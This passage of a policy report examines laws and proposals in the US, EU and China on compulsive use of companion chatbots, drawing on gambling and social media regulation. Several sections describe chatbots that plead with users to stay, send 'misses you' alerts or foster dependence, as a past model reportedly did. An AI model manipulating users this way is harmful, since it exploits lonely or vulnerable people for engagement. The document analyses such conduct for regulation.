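Social media companies have had few specific duties to look for users in trouble, so American plaintiffs have asked juries to hold them responsible for harm already done. In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. She claimed that the companies had designed Instagram and YouTube to be addictive. Focusing on design lets plaintiffs try to avoid the legal protection that American platforms have for what their users post.

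A jury ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June 2026 (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

The $6 million in damages is trivial for companies of this size. At Meta's 2022 revenue per user, it equals a year's revenue from about 150,000 users. The award compensates one person and doesn't require either company to change its product. Many similar verdicts could make addictive design expensive, but only if appeals courts uphold the legal theory behind them. The US states suing Meta can also ask a court to order changes to its products.

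The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their design poses to users' wellbeing. The European Commission can enforce this duty without proving that a particular person was harmed. In February 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the duty with features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. It also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spent on the app at night, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss.

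The remedies it proposed include disabling infinite scroll over time and adding effective breaks, including at night. TikTok had a right to respond before any final decision, which can carry a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. This approach is closer to gambling's duty of care than a damages award is, because the company is expected to notice signs of compulsive use and change the product. But there is no evidence yet of how such changes would affect people's use.

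### Why some rules changed behaviour and others didn't

A firm limit works even on someone who ignores warnings. The share of Dutch players depositing more than €700 fell by more than half in the first month, largely because operators had to stop them. The Norwegian trial suggests that messages can work too, but a phone call from a person had several times the effect of a letter, so millions of automated messages may achieve little.

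Limits are also more effective when they cover every company. Forrest and McHale contrast Germany with Belgium. Germany's €1,000 monthly deposit limit for online sports betting applies across all licensed operators. Belgium's €200 weekly limit applied to each website separately, so a gambler could double it by opening an account on a second site.

People are much more likely to use limits when they don't have to seek them out. Few teenagers used Instagram's optional break prompt, but most people in the digital-addiction experiment set limits once researchers gave them a tool. Norsk Tipping made customers choose a limit before playing riskier games. The Dutch rule goes further by making the block the default and requiring proof of income to lift it.

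Companies responded when they believed the regulator would act. British VIP schemes shrank by 70% under the threat of stricter rules, while many game companies ignored Belgium's ban. But even determined enforcement can move the problem elsewhere. *Regulatory Whack-a-mole*, a 2026 review covering 13 jurisdictions, found that limits on bonuses and other inducements had the strongest evidence of reducing the money gambled. Operators then directed more of their promotions at existing customers, who include the heaviest gamblers.

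### Which lessons depend on money changing hands

Loss limits, stake limits and affordability checks all work by limiting or checking payments. They could apply to a companion chatbot that sells credits, but they would do nothing for someone who talks all night on a free or flat-price plan. The equivalent for that person is a limit on time or messages, and there is much less evidence that such limits work.

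Payments also make rules easier to enforce. Gambling sites must verify their customers' identities, and banks can block transfers to unlicensed operators. But a person who reaches a time limit on a free chatbot can often open another account or switch to a different app within minutes. China's experience suggests that limits for minors depend heavily on reliable age checks at small companies as well as large ones.

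Other lessons don't depend on payments. A chatbot company could look for users who show signs of compulsive use and contact them personally. It could also stop sending them notifications encouraging them to return, just as British gambling operators must stop marketing to customers who show strong signs of harm. It could make new users choose a daily limit, and test all of these measures by comparing users who get them with a randomly chosen group who don't.

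A chatbot company that charges a flat fee might resist limits on use less than a casino does, because it spends less on inference when users log off. A company that profits from each extra message would have the same reason to resist them as a casino.

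## Which laws and proposals reach compulsive chatbot use, and what do they miss?

Few laws deal directly with compulsive chatbot use. The American statutes in force mostly require disclosures, such as telling users that a chatbot isn't human. The European Commission's latest proposals would regulate design, but adults would largely have to turn off addictive features themselves. Almost no rule changes how much a company earns when a user keeps chatting.

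Two invented users show where the gaps are.

- **The lonely adult** talks to a companion on a free app with advertisements from 11 p.m. to 3 a.m. most nights, and has tried and failed to cut back.
- **The credit buyer** subscribes to a companion app, runs out of messages every evening and buys another $5 of credits, which comes to about $150 a month. This person has also tried to stop.

Both are adults, and many of the rules protect only minors. The rules also differ in what they act on: information (what companies tell users or regulators), design, money (prices, payments and advertising) or outcomes (harm that has happened or is likely).

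| Rule | Acts mainly on | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Information | In force since November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Information | In force since January 2026 |
| GUARD Act, United States | Information, plus a ban for minors | Bill introduced in October 2025 |
| Rules on human-like AI, China | Information and design | Draft published in December 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 5, EU | Outcomes | In force since February 2025 |
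| KIDS Act, EU | Design, to protect minors | Proposed in September 2026 |
| Digital Fairness Act, EU | Design and money | Proposed in November 2026 |

### Reminders and crisis protocols in the United States

New York's law covers companion chatbots for users of any age. Operators must tell users they are not talking to a human at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues. They must also have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring the person to crisis services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

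The lonely adult would see notices at 11 p.m. and 2 a.m., neither of which suggests going to bed. The notices are useful to someone who believes the companion is a real person, but most people who stay up with a companion app presumably know it isn't. The credit buyer would get the same notices, and the law doesn't address their spending.

California's SB 243 requires operators to remind users to take a break, by default every three hours, but only if they know the user is a minor. Operators must tell adults they are talking to AI only if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. Operators also need a crisis protocol, and from July 2027 they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Those reports will cover crisis referrals and the protocols, but not hours of use or revenue.

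SB 243 lets injured users sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, points out that users can do this without waiting for a regulator to act. But they can sue only when a company breaches one of the law's own duties, and cultivating dependence in adults isn't a breach.

The original bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines and loot boxes do, or from encouraging them to use it more. The legislature removed this provision before passing the bill.

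The provision would have reached both test cases because it covered all users and did not depend on payment. It was also very broad. Good answers also encourage people to come back to a chatbot, so a court would have had to decide which kinds of encouragement the law covered.

Other American proposals focus on children. As introduced, the GUARD Act, a federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to minors and require them to verify every user's age. Companies would also have to tell adults every 30 minutes that the chatbot isn't human. Lonely adults and people who buy credits could continue as before once they had verified their age. Mills also lists a newer Connecticut statute, SB 5, among the state laws that restrict companion platforms.

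### Bans on designing for dependence

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, took a more direct approach in the draft rules it published in December 2025. They cover AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. Companies may not make it a design goal to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or induce dependence. They must also:

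- prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use
- watch for signs of dependence and intervene
- let people leave easily, without trying to stop them

These details come from the consultation draft, and the final rules may differ.

The ban on design goals misses companies that encourage dependence without having it as a goal, which the GPT-4o episode suggests can happen. The rule on leaving avoids this problem because it covers what the chatbot does when someone says goodbye. If a companion begged the lonely adult to stay, its maker would be in breach even if nobody had planned the reply.

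The lonely adult would also see prompts at 1 a.m. and 3 a.m. to pause. These are better than New York's notice because they at least address the right problem, but they seem unlikely to work, since few people respond to similar prompts on social media. The duty to intervene could help both users more, but it requires the company to monitor their emotions.

#### The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability

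The EU's AI Act already contains two bans that could apply to companion chatbots. One covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The other covers exploiting vulnerabilities that arise from a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both apply to AI systems whose objective or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour, so a regulator need not prove intent. But the distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

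Loneliness isn't on the list of vulnerabilities. A regulator could argue that an isolated person is in a vulnerable social situation, or that severe depression is a disability, but either argument might fail. For the credit buyer, being in debt might count as an economic situation. In both cases the regulator would then have to show that the chatbot's design was distorting behaviour and likely to cause significant harm. Researchers have not yet shown this for real users over any length of time. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, notes that the drafters did not have relationships with chatbots in mind.

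#### The KIDS Act

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026, partly to fill this gap. Article 14 would apply to AI companions and general chatbots that minors can access. Providers would have to avoid features that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are very small companies, keep monitoring those risks afterwards. By default, chatbots would not be allowed to use what a minor told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it.

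Roeingh mainly objects that nobody knows where attachment ends and dependency begins. A companion chatbot might remember that a child was lonely yesterday, say it missed them, and invite them to come back and talk. Each message looks harmless, and any harm comes from months of such messages. A company would have to predict that harm before release, and a design that suits a 17-year-old may affect a 10-year-old differently. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 does not expressly cover model training, which can produce the warm, agreeable behaviour that makes a chatbot feel like a friend.

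The KIDS Act might still help some adults by accident. If an app is open to minors and its maker builds only one version, everyone gets the safer design. But a company could avoid this by checking ages and keeping the more addictive version for adults, and then neither test case would benefit.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The Digital Fairness Act is the only proposal here that deals in detail with adults' compulsive use. The Commission published it on 11 November 2026 to replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices, which dates from 2005. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes the proposal and the KIDS Act as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

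The proposal would apply to any company that targets EU consumers, wherever the company is based. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover in large cross-border cases. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to agree to any of this, and the rules would apply one year after the final law enters into force.

#### Does it cover chatbots?

Article 17, on addictive features, covers some chatbots. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists the features that Article 17 treats as encouraging compulsive or excessive use: autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for daily streaks and "certain AI interactions". The last of these refers to features through which an AI system simulates a human relationship to encourage users to keep interacting, according to a report by Cailian Press, a Chinese financial news agency, on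 a draft that journalists saw shortly before publication. Under the draft, users would have the right to switch these features off.

A companion app fits that description well, but a general chatbot would fit it only in part, for example if it had a flirtatious voice mode. Someone who compulsively asks a plain chatbot factual questions, like the "epistemic rabbit hole" users in Shen and colleagues' study, would probably find nothing to switch off. However, *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the duty as covering features "designed, or reasonably foreseen" to encourage compulsive use, and a company whose A/B tests had shown this effect could hardly call it unforeseeable.

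#### Why continued use counts as a decision

European law on unfair practices protects people's "transactional decisions", such as buying something. Broadly, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional standards and is likely to lead consumers to make such a decision when they otherwise wouldn't.

Article 3(3) of the proposal makes clear that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. This brings apps that make money from attention within reach of a law written mainly for shops. Suppose the lonely adult says goodnight at midnight, the companion chatbot responds with a plea to stay, and they stay for another hour without buying anything. A regulator could argue that the plea caused the decision to stay. If only purchases counted, the regulator would struggle to identify any decision that the plea had distorted.

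The change would write into law an interpretation of the existing directive that had already emerged, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). It would mainly save regulators from having to argue the point in each case.

#### The off switch

For most addictive features, Article 17 requires companies only to let people turn them off. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that in early 2025 Commission officials were considering a stricter rule that would have these features off by default. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, says the Commission rejected this in its impact assessment, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience.

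Domínguez de Olazábal objects that the proposal leaves people to protect themselves against features companies deliberately design and test. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to have to opt in to such features. The respondents chose to take part, and the figure leaves out those who opposed action, so it doesn't measure public opinion. Evidence from social media supports the objection better, since people there rarely use limits they have to look for.

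Article 29 might help a little, because it bans interface designs that undermine compliance with the new rules. A company that made the switch hard to find could be in breach.

A person can turn off autoplay on a video app and still watch videos, but a lonely adult who turns off a companion app's simulated relationship loses the companion they use the app for. People who want to talk less without losing a friend would probably leave the feature on. A more useful rule would require separate switches for notifications, streaks and pleas to stay, so users could keep the character without the pressure.

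Some of that pressure might be illegal outright under Article 10, which bans manipulative interfaces and blacklists ten practices. According to Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, the blacklist in the leaked draft includes constant pressure to change a choice already made and misleading notifications that someone has contacted the user. A companion that keeps arguing after the user says goodbye resembles the first practice, and an alert saying that a character "misses you" resembles the second. But the drafters seem to have had pop-ups and checkout pages in mind, and it is unclear whether a chatbot's own words count as part of an interface.

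#### Credits, prices and advertisements

Article 14, on virtual currencies, would do more for users who buy credits. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), companies would have to show the real-money value of anything priced in a currency that users pay for. This should apply to companion apps too, because the blog's summary refers to traders in general, although press reports describe it as a rule for games.

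If €5 buys 500 credits and a message costs 20, the app would have to show that each message costs 20 cents. Seeing the price might make some people stop sooner, but the credit buyer already sees a €5 charge every night, and Article 14 wouldn't limit or delay an adult's next purchase. For minors, companies would have to disable virtual currencies until a parent approved them.

Stanciuc reports that the proposal would also require companies to publish the odds of paid loot boxes, stop offering them to under-18s and let everyone else disable them. If these rules cover the random cards that some companion apps sell, they would be the proposal's closest match to the ban on unpredictable rewards that California dropped.

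Two other articles depend on what a company knows about its users. Article 13 bans personalised prices that are likely to cause harm when the company knows "with reasonable certainty" that a customer is a minor or vulnerable. Article 12 bans advertising targeted by profiling if it is aimed at known minors or uses sensitive information such as health data. An app could not use the lonely adult's conversations about depression to choose advertisements for them, but it could still earn money by showing them other advertisements for as long as they kept using it.

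According to the blog, the impact assessment's preferred option included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities. The Commission left this ban out of Article 12. Both articles also say that companies don't have to process extra data to identify minors or vulnerable people. This protects privacy but gives companies a reason not to identify these users.

#### Who counts as vulnerable

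The proposal's general test of vulnerability also differs from that of the 2005 law, which refers to "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Article 5(3) would refer to disability, age, credulity, or "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a person's judgement.

Sibony and colleagues welcome this as recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. A recent bereavement is one example. Domínguez de Olazábal is more critical, arguing that tiredness, distress, money worries or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies can detect these states and adapt to them. A lonely adult at 2 a.m. may be in such a state without having suffered a misfortune that a court would call grave.

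### Rules that would change the incentive

*Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026), a policy brief written before the proposal came out, argues that addictive design follows predictably from business models that depend on engagement. If so, a company that has to drop one addictive feature still has a reason to look for another. Other rules could make the extra use these features produce less profitable.

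#### Spending caps

Suppose the credit buyer's nightly $5 pays for 250 messages at 2 cents each, and each message costs the company 0.2 cents to answer. The company makes $4.50 a night, or $135 over a 30-night month. If a rule capped spending on credits at $50 a month, the company would make $45 and gain nothing more after the tenth night.

A company can apply a cap like this without diagnosing users or reading their conversations. The cap may also do little harm to satisfied customers, as Amano and Simonov found when they simulated a cap on loot box spending. But the credit buyer could open an account with a second app, as gamblers do when limits apply to one site at a time. App stores handle many of these payments and could apply one cap across several apps, though not to purchases on the web.

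A spending cap would do nothing for the lonely adult, who never pays.

#### Limits on advertising to heavy users

A regulator could instead stop a companion app from showing advertisements to anyone who has already sent, say, 100 messages that day. Suppose advertising earns 0.3 cents a message, inference costs 0.2 cents, and the lonely adult sends 400 messages a night. Without the rule, the company makes 40 cents a night. With it, the company makes:

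100 × 0.3 − 400 × 0.2 = −50 cents

The company would now prefer this person to stop after 100 messages. It would have a financial reason to suggest that they go to bed, and to drop any feature that keeps people up.

The rule might lead a company to put more advertisements in the first 100 messages, or to try to sell a subscription when those messages run out. The company might also cut people off abruptly to save money, which could distress someone in the middle of a difficult conversation. The rule isn't needed yet where advertising brings in less than the company spends on inference.

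#### A duty of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers must put the interests of their patients and clients ahead of their own. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed a version of this duty for companies that hold sensitive information about their users. Two other legal scholars, Lina Khan and David Pozen, replied in 2019 that such a duty would conflict with the duty directors already owe to shareholders, especially at companies that depend on advertising revenue.

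Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act contains a narrow duty of loyalty for AI agents that make purchases for consumers. If an agent's provider is paid for suggesting a deal, or has another conflict of interest with the seller, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's approval, even if the consumer has told it to buy things without asking. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at William Fry, calls this "a duty of loyalty" in the form of a product specification.

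Article 26 doesn't cover companions that only talk, though their makers can have a similar conflict of interest. A similar rule for these companions might forbid them from recommending more credits without disclosing that their maker profits from the sale. Disclosure alone would probably not stop the credit buyer, who already knows where the money goes. A full duty of loyalty would forbid the company from selling credits to someone it knows is trying to stop, which is close to what British gambling operators must do when they see strong signs of harm. It would also cover the lonely adult, since the duty wouldn't depend on payment. But it would be hard to enforce, because a company can defend almost any feature that increases use by pointing to the users who like it.

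#### Liability

Liability makes companies pay for harm after it happens, so lawmakers don't have to specify in advance which features are addictive. Mills reports that companion companies have settled five lawsuits over harm to users.

How strongly this discourages a company depends on how many injured people sue and win. Suppose a feature adds $2 million to yearly profit and seriously harms ten people, and a successful claim costs $6 million, the amount awarded in the Los Angeles case against Meta and Google. If each person has a 2% chance of suing and winning, the expected cost is:

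10 × 2% × $6 million = $1.2 million

The feature still pays. It stops paying once the chance rises above about 3.3%.

Liability works best for rare, severe and provable harm. A lonely adult who is tired at work every day has probably lost too little to interest a lawyer, and would struggle to prove that the chatbot was the cause. Someone who buys credits can at least show receipts for the money spent. A fixed sum per violation, as in SB 243, makes claims over small losses more worthwhile, but only if the law defines encouraging compulsive use as a violation.

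### Objections to regulating use

#### Autonomy

The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) calls addictive design a "made-up category". It argues that the Commission has no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could equally describe books and television.

The objection is strong against the word "excessive", because someone else has to decide how much conversation is too much. It is weaker against "compulsive", because the lonely adult is trying to cut back, unlike someone who gladly reads until dawn. A rule also doesn't have to depend on a diagnosis, since a manipulative reply to a goodbye can keep people talking whether or not they are addicted.

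Rules also differ in how much they restrict users' choices. An off switch doesn't restrict them at all, and a spending cap that users can raise after a day's wait only stops them from raising it on impulse.

According to Cailian Press, the German government would rather amend the existing consumer directives than replace one with a regulation, and says the Commission has not shown why a regulation is needed. The Commission estimates that the whole act would bring benefits of €13.7 billion a year, including the value of time saved, against recurring costs to business of €678 million. Most of the act's rules have nothing to do with chatbots, so these totals are little help in judging whether Article 17 is worth having.

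#### Free speech

In the United States, companies can argue that a chatbot's replies are speech and that the First Amendment limits how the government can restrict them. Character.AI's maker made this argument when the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide sued the company. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech and let most of the claims proceed. The case then settled, so no higher court ruled on the question.

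A ban on chatbots telling users "I'll miss you" is therefore much more open to challenge than a cap on what users can spend. Mandatory reminders and limits on advertisements fall somewhere in between, because American courts also place some limits on laws that compel statements or restrict commercial speech.

#### Privacy

Rules for minors usually require companies to find out which users are minors. Under the GUARD Act, every adult who wanted a companion chatbot would have to prove their age, and many would dislike linking their identity to such private conversations. But privacy law can also require age checks. Mills reports that Italy fined the companion app Replika €5 million under the EU's data protection law, partly for inadequate age verification.

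Detecting dependence from conversations, as the Chinese draft requires, is even more intrusive. A company can enforce caps on spending or advertising with only a count of payments or messages, which it already has.

#### People who benefit

Companion chatbots can relieve loneliness in the short term, and rules that make them less warm or limit their memory could take that relief away. The KIDS Act's limit on memory is one such rule. Roeingh points out that a chatbot that forgets a child's suicidal thoughts from the night before could miss a warning the next day, which is why the proposal makes an exception for safety. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots in October 2025 for a related reason, saying its restrictions were so broad that they might end up keeping minors from using such products at all.

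A person who talks to a companion for half an hour each evening would rarely reach the thresholds in the examples above, but someone who is housebound and happily talks to one for most of the day would reach them constantly. If the company loses money on that person after the first 100 messages, it may cut them off or push them onto a paid plan. A limit on advertising would therefore also need a rule that stops companies from cutting off heavy users without warning.
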